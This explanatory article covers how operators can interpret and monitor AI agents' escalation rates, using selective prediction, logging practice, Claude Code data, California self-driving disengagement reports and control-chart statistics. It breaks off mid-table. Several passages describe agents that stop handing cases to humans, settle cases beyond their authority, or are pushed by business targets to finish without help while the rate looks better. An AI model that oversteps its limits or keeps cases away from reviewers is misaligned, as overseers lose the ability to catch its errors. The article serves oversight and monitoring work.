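# What changes in an AI agent's escalation rate reveal about its safety

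## What an escalation rate measures and why one number is ambiguous

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses "AI agent" to mean an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A deployed agent does real work, such as answering customers, processing invoices or editing a company's software. Few organisations let an agent finish every case alone. An agent escalates when it hands a case or decision to a human instead of acting on it alone, and its escalation rate is the share of all cases in a period that it escalates.

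What triggers an escalation varies between systems. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a customer service agent on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. Monitoring software passed a chat to a human worker when the agent could not solve the problem or the customer grew frustrated, and workers could also take over a chat on their own judgement. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stops on its own to ask the user. According to Anthropic, 35% of Claude Code's stops offer the user a choice between approaches, 12% request missing credentials or access, and 11% seek approval before an action. An agent that stops because it lacks a password is not in doubt about the answer, so a rate that counts all these stops together combines different reasons for stopping.

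Operators watch the escalation rate because it helps them plan staffing and is easy to record, since they can count how often the agent called for help without judging whether it was right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises operators to convert any rate they choose into the number of cases people will have to handle. Microsoft lists the escalation rate among its standard measures for agents built in Copilot Studio. It also lists the deflection rate, the share of requests that self-service resolves without a human, which it calls the key metric for any first-line support agent. With a target like that, a falling escalation rate looks like success. Salesforce staff exchanged high fives when the company's support agent reached a handoff rate of 1%, VentureBeat reported, but the company later raised the rate to 5% to get better outcomes for customers.

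### Confidence, coverage and selective risk

The simplest model of escalation comes from selective prediction, the study of models that may decline to answer when their confidence is low. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) traces the idea to papers that Chow published in 1957 and 1970. For each case x, the agent produces an answer and a confidence score c(x). The operator sets a threshold t, and the agent escalates every case where c(x) is below t.

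- Escalation rate: E(t) = P(c(x) < t)
- Coverage, the share of cases the model answers itself: 1 − E(t) = P(c(x) ≥ t)
- Selective risk, the error rate on the cases it answers itself: r(t) = P(answer wrong | c(x) ≥ t)

Raising the threshold lowers coverage. If the score is any good, it also lowers selective risk, because the cases the model was most likely to get wrong drop out first. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their network was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, its results on test images were as follows.

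| Share declined | Coverage | Error rate on the images it answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 97.8% | 5.7% |
| 6.8% | 93.2% | 3.8% |
| 15.3% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 21.4% | 78.6% | 0.9% |

The benefit of a higher threshold depends on how well the score ranks cases. If scores were random, raising the threshold would send more cases to people without changing the error rate on the rest. Heng and Soh (2025) show in *Know When to Abstain* that the best possible score is a likelihood ratio, which is how typical a case is of those the model gets right divided by how typical it is of those it gets wrong. Nobody has access to the true ratio, so real systems use substitutes. For language-model agents, the substitute is often the model's stated confidence.

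Those stand-ins differ considerably in quality. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5% when they answered every question. On the half of the cases where each was most confident, Sonnet 5 got 83.7% right and GPT-5.4 got 79.2%. The researchers then found the smallest share of cases that humans would have to review for agent and reviewers together to reach 76% reliability, assuming reviewers get 90% of their cases right. That share was 29.6% for Sonnet 5 and 39.2% for GPT-5.4.

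So a lower rate can indicate a better agent, or at least one that better judges when to escalate. But GLM-5.2, which had the lowest rate in the same comparison at 10.9%, did not qualify. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the target, with a statistical lower bound of 72.5%. It would have needed a review rate of about 32% to qualify.

The escalation rate E(t) = P(c(x) < t) can also change for three reasons. The operator can move the threshold t. A new model, prompt or round of training can change the scores c(x) that the same cases receive. Or the cases can change while the agent stays the same. For example, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so a team that takes on harder projects will see more questions from an unchanged agent.

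The threshold need not be a setting that anyone chose, either. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, gave eight language models decisions to make, along with a hint of stated accuracy, and estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. For GPT-5-mini it was about 53% and for its smaller sibling GPT-5-nano about 91%. Swapping one for the other would transform the escalation rate with no change in the work. (Where the threshold ought to sit depends on what an error costs compared with a person's time.)

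### The four outcomes behind the rate

Selective prediction treats a case as fit for escalation if the model would get it wrong. Some cases need a human for other reasons, such as a payment that exceeds the agent's authority, and an agent that settles such a case correctly has still overstepped. It is therefore useful to separate whether a case needed a human from whether the agent escalated it.

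Suppose an insurer's claims agent receives 10,000 cases in a week, 1,000 of which need a human, and handles them as follows.

| | Agent escalates | Agent handles alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a human | 750 needed escalations | 250 missed escalations | 1,000 |
| Does not need a human | 450 needless escalations | 8,550 rightly handled alone | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |

Three proportions describe the table. Let p be the share of cases that need a human, here 10%. Let R be escalation recall, the share of those cases that the agent hands over, here 75%. And let F be the share of the other cases that it escalates needlessly, here 5%. Cases that need a human contribute pR to the escalation rate and the others contribute (1 − p)F, which gives

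E = pR + (1 − p)F

or, for the claims agent, 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12%. The operator's log contains E. It does not contain p, R or F, and infinitely many combinations of the three produce the same 12%.

Epidemiologists know this equation well because it also describes a medical test with false positives and false negatives. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it and solves it for the true prevalence. In the notation used here, the result is p = (E − F) / (R − F). Using it requires knowing R and F, and it fails if they are equal, because the agent then escalates both sorts of case equally often. In the paper's worked example, 12 of 225 pregnant women and girls who took a rapid HIV test tested positive, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's known error rates gives a prevalence of 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7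 percentage points, mostly because the study that measured those error rates included only 32 people without the infection. An operator who has never measured R and F can estimate p even less precisely.

Escalation precision, the share of escalated cases that needed a human, equals pR/E. For the claims agent it is 750 out of 1,200, or 62.5%. Precision is the easier of the two qualities to observe, since people look at every escalated case anyway, but an agent can have high precision and still keep most of the cases that needed a human. In a test reported in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an agent judged 60 possible frauds, and a rule sent a case to a human if the agent asked for one or if it contradicted a classifier whose score was clear-cut. The rule escalated two cases, a rate of 3.3%, and the agent had been wrong on both, so precision was 100%. Of the 58 cases it kept, the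 agent got 39 right. If every agent error counts as a case that needed a human, then p was 35%, F was zero and R was 2 out of 21, under 10%. The sample is small, but the researchers designed the rule after seeing where the agent failed, which should, if anything, have made the rule look better.

### Three ways from 12% to 8%

Suppose the claims agent's escalation rate falls from 12% to 8%, or from 1,200 cases a week to 800. We can explain the fall in three ways, each time solving for one unknown while holding the other two at their old values.

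| | p | R | F | Needless per week | Missed per week | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: rate of 12% | 10% | 75% | 5% | 450 | 250 | 62.5% |
| Fewer claims need a human | 4.3% | 75% | 5% | 479 | 107 | 40% |
| Fewer needless escalations | 10% | 75% | 0.6% | 50 | 250 | 94% |
| Lower escalation recall | 10% | 35% | 5% | 450 | 650 | 44% |

Reviewers save the same amount of time in all three cases. If fewer claims need a human, perhaps because a season of storm damage has ended, the agent is no better or worse than before. It misses fewer cases because there are fewer to miss. If F has fallen, the agent has learned to settle routine claims that it used to pass on, and reviewers receive 400 fewer unnecessary cases a week. This improves efficiency but not safety, because the agent still misses 250 cases. If R has fallen, the agent now settles 400 claims a week on its own that it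 would previously have handed to a person, and missed escalations rise from 250 to 650.

Reviewing the escalated cases only partly separates the possible explanations. A jump in precision to 94% would point to fewer needless escalations. But precision would be 40% under the harmless explanation, an easier caseload, and 44% under the dangerous one, lower recall, and ordinary disagreement between reviewers could obscure a gap that small. Reviewing escalated cases establishes only the product pR, which is how many needed escalations arrived. Separating how many cases needed a human (p) from the fraction of them the agent caught (R) requires evidence about the cases the agent did not escalate.

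Real agents show the same gap between precision and recall. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled essential information in database and programming tasks and counted how often models asked about it. On the database tasks, about 55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's questions and 54% of Claude Opus 4.6's were relevant, but GPT-5.3-Codex uncovered 14% of the missing or unclear details and Opus 4.6 uncovered 61%. Good performance on ordinary cases doesn't guarantee recall either. In the 400 simulated healthcare episodes of *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026), the models were highly accurate on clean cases but often failed to escalate when they should have. Some developers publish both measures. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports handoff precision and recall above 90% for a customer-triage agent, but those are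 test results, and R can change after launch.

An actual fall is likely to be a mix of the three accounts. Lowering the threshold, for example, reduces both R and F. The claims agent's rate would also fall to 8% if R were 57.5% and F were 2.5%, and the agent would then miss 425 cases a week. A steady rate is no easier to interpret than a falling one. If the share of claims needing a human doubled to 20% while recall dropped to 40%, the rate would stay at 12%, but the agent would miss 1,200 cases a week, nearly five times as many as before.

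Several things can change p, R and F. The incoming cases may change, and Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) found in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* that models abstain too little on unfamiliar ones. The agent's confidence may be wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition they tested. Training or business targets may reward the agent for finishing without help. Trinh and colleagues point out that on benchmarks that score only the final result, a lucky guess scores as well as asking a question would have. Reviewers' reactions to escalations can also affect the rate, since workers who tire of them may press for a threshold that sends them fewer or put less effort into those they get. On Taobao, Wang and colleagues saw workers send fewer messages after the software had passed them a frustrated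 customer.

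## Recording escalations so that rates can be compared over time

An operator can look for these causes only if this month's rate counts the same thing as last month's. That depends on what the log contains, and the operator usually can't add a missing field to old records.

### The unit counted

An escalation rate can be calculated from agent logs per case, session, turn or action. A case is one piece of work, such as a claim or a customer's problem. A session is one continuous stretch of interaction, and a single case can take several sessions if, for example, the customer leaves to find a receipt. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and an action is a single use of a tool.

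Suppose a coding agent gets 100 tasks a month and uses tools 20 times per task. In March it asks one question in each of 40 tasks. In April it asks three questions in each of 30 tasks.

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one question | 40 of 100 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Turns that end in a question | 40 of 140 (29%) | 90 of 190 (47%) |
| Questions per 100 actions | 2 | 4.5 |

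The agent became more independent in April when measured by escalations per task, but less independent when measured by escalations per turn or per action. The per-turn rate is especially hard to interpret because each question ends one turn and the answer starts another, so extra questions increase the denominator as well as the numerator.

For safety, the case is usually the best main unit, since whether a human should decide normally depends on the case as a whole. An agent that can move money may be an exception, because each payment might need its own approval. Not everyone can count cases, however. Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests from its customers' agents into sessions, so it counts those agents' individual tool calls. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study of Claude Code activity logs, defines a turn as a run of interactions between two human inputs, then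 groups turns into sessions because productivity figures fit sessions more naturally. An operator who logs every event with a case number, session number and time can calculate any of these rates later.

### Who triggered the handover

Strictly speaking, an escalation is a case the agent itself refers to a person. But cases also reach people by other routes, and a single "transferred" flag in the log mixes them all together.

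| Trigger | Example | What an increase might mean |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own doubt | The agent can't tell whether a policy covers the damage | Harder cases, or a more cautious agent |
| A fixed rule | The claim exceeds a spending limit | More large claims, or a lower limit |
| A separate monitor | Software detects an angry customer | More angry customers, or a more sensitive monitor |
| The user | The customer asks for a person | Worse service, or a button that is easier to find |
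| A user who gave up | The customer closes the chat and phones instead | The agent is failing without handing over |

Suppose a claims agent escalates 1,200 claims a week, 700 because it is unsure and 500 because they exceed a spending limit. Repair costs then rise and push another 400 claims over the limit, while escalations from uncertainty fall to 300. The total is still 1,200. The agent may have become much worse at recognising difficult claims, or the limit may now catch claims that the agent would have been unsure about anyway. To tell which, the operator needs to log every trigger that applied to each claim, not just the first.

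Customers who give up are the hardest to count because no handoff takes place. A chat that the customer abandoned can look just like one that the agent resolved. One partial remedy is to check whether the same customer contacted the company again within a few days, through any channel.

Technical failures cause a similar problem. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, point out that a log may not distinguish an agent that declined to decide from one that timed out. Their draft protocol, a shared format for recording work between people and agents, records abstention and escalation as separate events. In one of their examples, an agent proposes a refund above a policy limit and requests review. The reviewer changes the amount, which pushes it over a second limit and sends the case to another reviewer. This single case therefore includes two handovers,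 the second caused by the reviewer's edit.

### Reasons, versions and baselines

The trigger records who or what started a handover, and a reason code records why. "Missing password", "unclear request" and "conflicting evidence" might all come from the agent, but an operator would respond to each differently. A short list of codes with room for a written explanation is easier to compare over time than free text alone. If "other" becomes the most common code, the list needs revising. The operator should then keep using the old codes alongside the new ones for a while so that rates before and after the change can be compared.

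Each record also needs to include the model version, prompt, tools and threshold in use. Without these details, an operator who sees the rate rise on the day a new prompt is introduced can't check whether it rose only for cases that used that prompt. Similarly, an agent that loses access to the payments database may escalate cases it used to settle, although its judgement hasn't changed. The same details should be recorded for cases the agent handled alone, since those make up most of the rate's denominator.

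Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting escalation rates and other measures for two to four weeks to establish a baseline, then matching later shifts to changes in the model or configuration. It also recommends updating the baseline on a rolling basis, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones, because comparisons with a baseline frozen at launch will eventually flag every day as unusual. But if the rate drops by a tenth of a percentage point each week, a rolling baseline drops with it, and no single week looks unusual. Keeping the original baseline as a second line on the chart is an easy way to show the cumulative change.

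### What the system holds fixed

Even a perfectly labelled rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the system selects cases to escalate. With a fixed threshold, the rate rises if harder cases lower the agent's scores.

With a fixed review quota, the system instead escalates a set share q of cases, starting with the lowest scores. The escalation rate stays at q, but the implied threshold can change. This threshold is the score t_q at which P(c(x) < t_q) = q. Suppose the claims agent normally uses a threshold of 0.80, and then a storm brings a week of harder claims.

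| Confidence score | Claims in an ordinary week | Claims in the storm week |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 300 | 500 |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 400 | 700 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 500 | 800 |
| 0.80 or above | 8,800 | 8,000 |
| Escalation rate, fixed threshold of 0.80 | 12% | 20% |
| Escalation rate, fixed quota of 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Implied threshold under the quota | 0.80 | 0.70 |

In the storm week, the quota makes the agent handle alone 800 claims that it would have escalated in an ordinary week. In an easy week, it makes the agent escalate claims that it could have settled. The escalation rate doesn't show either effect, so the operator has to track the implied threshold.

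A quota may also be a fixed number of cases instead of a share. If reviewers have time for 1,200 claims and the total doubles from 10,000 to 20,000, the escalation rate falls from 12% to 6% even though neither the agent nor the difficulty of the claims has changed. An operator can create such a quota unintentionally, for example if a manager adjusts the threshold each Monday to suit the number of staff on duty.

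Some thresholds adjust automatically, and their effect depends on the target. One that aims for a particular escalation rate is a quota with a delay. Suppose the claims system starts the storm at 0.80 and each week changes its threshold by half the gap between its 12% target and the actual rate:

next t = t + 0.5 × (0.12 − E)

If the harder claims keep coming and scores are evenly spread within each band, the escalation rate will be 20% in the first week, then 16.8%, 14.9% and 13.7%. The rate falls because the agent is keeping more of the doubtful claims. The claims are still as hard as they were in the first week, although a chart of the rate would make the problem appear to be resolving itself.

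The system can instead adjust its threshold to keep the error rate steady on the cases the agent answers itself. A rising escalation rate then measures how much more human help the system needs to maintain the same quality. But the system can only adjust the threshold this way if people check some of those answers, and if the checks take a month, the threshold will be a month behind.

Either way, the operator should store each case's score and the threshold that applied to it. The operator can then calculate what share of cases scored below a fixed reference point, such as 0.80, even if the actual threshold changed. This works only as long as a given score corresponds to the same chance of being right, which may change considerably when the model changes.

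### Anthropic's measurements of Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy shows how much these choices matter. Anthropic collected complete sessions from Claude Code, its own product, and used 500,000 of them to compare the agent's questions with users' interruptions. It also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other companies' software uses its models. Claude estimated how complex the tasks were and whether a human was involved, and Anthropic checked these classifications against internal data where it could.

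On Claude Code, both the agent's questions and users' interruptions became more frequent as tasks grew more complex, and the questions increased faster. On the API, by contrast, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. The two findings are compatible because the first counts questions and interruptions, while the second measures the share of actions that involved a person. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give the agent more freedom. The API percentages are upper bounds, since Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

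The reasons for stopping also vary. Besides offering choices and asking for access or approval, Claude Code stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21% of its stops) and to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%). When people interrupted, 32% of the time they did so to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% of the time because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 7% of the time, they had received enough help to continue on their own, which shouldn't be counted as a failure by the agent.

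Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the escalation rate fell, because people can intervene without being asked and an agent can ask questions that nobody needed to answer. Fewer interventions might mean that the agent needed less correction or that people watched it less closely. The higher success rate makes the first explanation more likely, although Anthropic reports success only for the hardest category of task, and Claude judged which tasks succeeded.

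Claude Code users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns. More experienced users interrupted it in about 9%, even though they let more actions run without approving each one. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in. It acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action.

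Anthropic also cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments, that it may ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. It adds that the Claude Code data come overwhelmingly from software engineering, where people can test an agent's work more easily than in many other fields, and that the user population was changing, with the number of Claude Code users doubling between January and mid-February 2026. An operator whose user base is growing that fast should calculate the rate separately for new and established users.

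### What current platforms record

Commercial platforms have simpler built-in metrics. AWS's *AI agent metrics* describes those for Amazon Connect, the company's customer service software. "AI Handoffs" is the number of contacts that agents escalated to people. "AI Handoff Rate" is the percentage of contacts that had "escalation to human agents or additional support", which is slightly broader, so the two may not match exactly. Neither definition separates escalations by trigger, so one made because the customer demanded a person could count the same as one made because the agent was unsure. The platform does record how many different agents are active, identifying each by name and version, and it uses a language model to score whether each session resolved the customer's problem.

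Microsoft's Copilot Studio lists an escalation rate and a deflection rate. Claude Code can export its activity through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data, so the operator can choose the unit. CHAP, still a draft at version 0.2, would record the most about each handover, including a reviewer's changes to the agent's work and the reasons for them. A platform's total is probably enough for staffing, but to judge safety an operator will generally need to add the trigger, the reason and the threshold to the log.

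### California's disengagement reports

California in effect ran a public experiment in comparing handover rates. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars to report their "disengagements" each year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the self-driving mode because the technology had detected a failure or because safety required the test driver to take control. Companies also had to report the miles they drove, and newspapers and the companies themselves calculated miles per disengagement from the two figures.

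Fortune (2016) reported that Google's cars signalled for the driver to take over 272 times between September 2014 and November 2015, and that the distance between these events grew from 785 miles to 5,318. Google also simulated what would have happened if drivers hadn't taken control. According to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, Google classified 13 disengagements as cases where the car would have hit something. A count of the car's own requests for help would be a poor guide to how often a person had to prevent a collision.

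Apple's disengagement figures show how much a rate depends on which events are counted. In July 2018 Apple began to flag "important disengagements", which it described to the DMV as situations that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation, as Consumer Watchdog reported. It had 28 of these in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) put the figure at 1.1 miles when all the data were counted. Apple then reported 118 miles per disengagement for 2019 and 145 for 2020, which Fortune (2021) took as a sign of improvement. It may have been, but neither number can be compared with 1.1 or 2,005 without knowing which events Apple counted.

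The count also depended on the drivers. An analyst quoted by the Detroit News said some drivers are more conservative than others and less willing to see whether the car will recover by itself. 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* distinguishes between takeovers that prevented an accident, precautionary ones that turned out to be unnecessary, and ones made as a courtesy to other traffic. Kyle Vogt, co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, complained that the reporting rule encouraged companies to test in easier places to keep their numbers down, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*.

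Cruise's own figures had the same weakness. Its cars went 7,635 miles per disengagement in the first half of 2019 and 20,110 in the second, VentureBeat reported, after the company had upgraded its technology and revised its testing procedures. The totals alone don't show how much each change contributed. Vogt called it "a myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use, and Waymo wrote on Twitter that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its system, according to Claims Journal (2020). Both companies had a stake in how people read the numbers. Cruise still announced its 2020 average of one disengagement per 28,520 miles, which The Robot Report quoted.

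In its last annual release under the old system, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the California DMV describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also left out cars operating under deployment permits, which companies need for commercial service.

On April 28, 2026, the California DMV adopted rules that end disengagement reporting. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says the old reports gave no meaningful safety insights because they covered any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. But the old regulation covered only detected failures and takeovers required for safety, so even the regulator's account of what companies had to count differs from the regulation's text.

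The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* instead requires companies testing with a driver to report each takeover that responds to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the car from driving reliably. Companies must report these takeovers monthly, with the time, place and cause, and must include an event even if a simulation predicted a harmless outcome. Separate reports cover hard braking and driverless cars that get stuck in traffic. These reporting requirements start 120 days after the rules take effect.

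The new definition should remove many courtesy takeovers from the count, but companies must now judge whether a car that made a poor decision was malfunctioning. They also no longer have to report who initiated each counted takeover. In the old reports, only that field distinguished a car's request for help from a driver's decision to step in.

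## Testing whether the rate has moved and whether the cases or the agent changed

Even an agent that never changes will have a slightly different escalation rate each week, because the cases differ. Before looking for a cause, an operator needs to know how big a difference chance alone would produce.

### Chance variation

If every case has the same chance E of escalation, independently of the others, then the rate over n cases has a standard error of √(E(1 − E)/n). This is roughly how far the observed rate typically lands from E. For the claims agent, with 10,000 claims a week and a rate of 12%, it is 0.325 percentage points. A control chart plots each week's rate between two limits, and a week outside them calls for an investigation. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* places the limits three standard errors either side of the long-run rate:

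limits = E ± 3√(E(1 − E)/n)

For the claims agent they are about 11.0% and 13.0%, so a fall to 8% is much too large to be luck.

A change in the escalation rate is harder to detect in a smaller group of cases. Suppose 200 claims a week are for water damage, and the agent escalates 12% of those too. The standard error is 2.3 points, and the limits are about 5% and 19%. A fall to 8% means 16 escalations instead of 24, well within the limits. If the rate stayed at 8%, only about 7% of weeks would fall below the lower limit, and the operator would wait 14 weeks on average for a signal.

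With 66 claims a week or fewer, the lower limit is zero or negative, so even a week with no escalations can't fall below it. *PCHART Statement*, from the manual for the statistics package SAS, describes limits based on a chosen probability, which suit small counts better. But if a case type has only 20 claims a week, an unchanged agent will escalate none of them in about 8% of weeks, so the operator has little choice but to pool several weeks.

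Watching many case types at once produces more false alarms. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, a three-sigma chart (one with limits at three standard errors) gives a false alarm about once every 370 points. An operator with a single weekly chart would therefore see one about every seven years, while an operator with 30 weekly charts would see one about every 12 weeks.

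The formula also assumes that cases are independent, and they often aren't. If a repair shop submits five claims with the same form missing, the agent may escalate all five for that reason. When cases come in groups of m and outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the claims agent's standard error rises to 0.48 points and its limits widen to about 10.6% and 13.4%.

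Repeat users can matter much more than this. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public chat logs to estimate how a model's refusal affects whether the user continues the conversation. In the largest set, 93% of the 36,410 conversations came from internet addresses that appeared more than once. Allowing for repeat users made the standard error of the estimate for one model 6.55 times as large. This was the most extreme case, and it concerns the effect of refusals, not their frequency. An operator can still apply the same correction to an escalation rate by treating customers as the independent units.

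Weekly cycles widen the limits too. Suppose the claims agent escalates 10% of claims on weekdays and 17% at weekends, with the same number of claims every day, so that the weekly rate is still 12%. A daily chart that ignores the cycle would have limits of 9.4% and 14.6%, and every weekend would set off an alarm. Limits calculated from the observed spread between days would be about 2% and 22%, too wide to be much use. Comparing Saturdays with Saturdays, or using whole weeks, works better.

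### Detecting slow drift

A three-sigma chart judges each week separately, so ten slightly low weeks in a row may never cause an alarm. Two other charts accumulate evidence over time. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) blends each new rate with the previous average:

z_i = λx_i + (1 − λ)z_{i−1}

x_i is the rate in week i, and λ is the weight on the latest week, between 0 and 1. If σ is the standard error of one week's rate, the limits settle at E ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ)), where the operator chooses L. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the limits for water damage are about 9.7% and 14.3%. If the rate fell to exactly 8% and stayed there, the average would be 11.2%, 10.6% and 10.0% in the first three weeks, then fall below the lower limit in the fourth, at 9.6%.

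The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up shortfalls. To detect a fall, the operator calculates

C_i = max(0, C_{i−1} + (E − x_i)/σ − k)

and investigates when C exceeds a limit h. A second sum with the sign reversed detects increases. The allowance k is usually half the shift the operator wants to find, measured in standard errors, and it stops small random shortfalls from accumulating. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, water damage claims at 8% would add about 1.24 to the sum each week and pass the limit in the fifth.

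The same textbook chapter compares the average number of points before each chart signals.

| Shift in standard errors | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA (λ = 0.2, L = 2.938) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

For the whole claims caseload, half a standard error is only 16 claims a week. The CUSUM would take about nine months to detect a shift of that size, and the three-sigma chart would take about three years. The three-sigma chart is slightly faster for very large shifts, so Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* recommends running it alongside one of the others.

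Wider limits mean fewer false alarms but slower detection, which can be a worthwhile trade. In Montana State University's tables, raising L from 3.0 to 3.1 with λ = 0.2 lengthens the average time to a false alarm from 560 points to 761, while the average time to detect a shift of one standard error rises only from 10.8 points to 11.7.

*KAISEN* (2026) measured how the choice of CUSUM limit affects detection and false alarms in clinical risk models. It made 48 monitoring runs covering 16 diseases, introduced a shift partway through each, and tried three limits. The lowest limit detected the shift in 41 runs, with an average delay of 1.5 monitoring windows, but gave 59 false alarms. The highest detected it in 38 runs, with an average delay of 2.9 windows, and gave 11 false alarms. The average delays exclude missed shifts, so they understate how much the higher limit hinders detection.

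The average time to a false alarm can also be misleading. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that a test can meet a requirement on the average even if its false alarms are concentrated early on. Even the ordinary CUSUM in the table, which averages 465 weeks to a false alarm, has roughly a one in ten chance of one in its first year.

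### Tests that allow continuous checking

Sometimes the operator knows when a change might have begun, for example because a new prompt went live on Monday. An ordinary significance test can compare the rates before and after that date, provided the operator decides in advance how many cases to collect. In practice, people often check every day and stop as soon as the result is significant at the 5% level. Each extra check raises the probability of a false positive, which reaches about 19% with ten evenly spaced checks.

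*Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) addresses this problem for A/B tests, which assign users or cases to two versions at random. It uses sequential testing, in which the evidence remains valid no matter when the operator checks it.

The simplest version is the sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the operator wants to know whether the rate for water damage has fallen from 12% to 8%. The score begins at 1. Each escalated claim multiplies it by 0.08/0.12, or 0.667, and each claim the agent handles alone multiplies it by 0.92/0.88, or 1.045. If the true rate is still 12%, the average multiplier is

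0.12 × 0.667 + 0.88 × 1.045 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. It follows that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the operator looks. If the rate really has fallen to 8%, the score will reach 20 after about 350 claims, or less than two weeks.

This is much faster than the 14 weeks the control chart needed, but the comparison favors the test, which has a higher risk of a false alarm and started when the change did. The test also performs badly if the true rate is 11%, because the score then tends to shrink. The mixture sequential probability ratio test deals with this by averaging the score over many possible new rates. The operator can calculate an "always valid" p-value from either test by dividing 1 by the highest score so far. *A New Framework for Online Testing of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect* (2020) gives the formal condition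 that, if nothing has changed, the chance that this p-value is s or less when the operator stops is at most s, for any stopping rule.

These tests are less suitable for open-ended monitoring. If an operator ran the 12%-against-8% test on the full caseload and nothing changed for a week, the score would shrink to about e⁻⁹⁵. After a real fall to 8%, it would then take more than 11,000 claims to bring the score back to 1. A CUSUM avoids this because it never goes below zero, so a long period without change doesn't offset later evidence of a fall. However, a CUSUM left running will eventually give a false alarm.

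*E-detectors* (2022) extends the CUSUM to cases that aren't independent or identically distributed, and still guarantees a minimum average time to a false alarm. This is attractive for agent logs, where neither assumption usually holds. However, *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that the user must specify in advance the possibilities before and after the change, and that the two sets can't overlap. For example, an operator could test for a change from rates of 11% or more to rates below 11%, but couldn't just test whether anything had changed.

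### Separating case mix from behaviour

Once the operator knows that the rate has moved, the next job is to find out whether the cases or the agent changed. The total rate is an average over case types. If s_j is type j's share of the cases and e_j is its escalation rate, then E = Σ s_j e_j, so the total can move because the shares change, the rates change, or both. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate the two, which she used to compare death rates between populations with different age structures. With a prime marking the later period, the formulas are:

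- Mix effect: Σ (s′_j − s_j) × (e_j + e′_j)/2
- Behaviour effect: Σ (e′_j − e_j) × (s_j + s′_j)/2

The two effects add up exactly to the change in the total rate.

Suppose the insurer divides its claims into routine and unusual ones. Between one month and the next, the figures change as follows.

| | Share before | Share after | Rate before | Rate after | Mix effect | Behaviour effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
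| Routine | 80% | 60% | 5% | 3% | −0.80 | −1.40 |
| Unusual | 20% | 40% | 40% | 25.5% | +6.55 | −4.35 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 12% | 12% | +5.75 | −5.75 |

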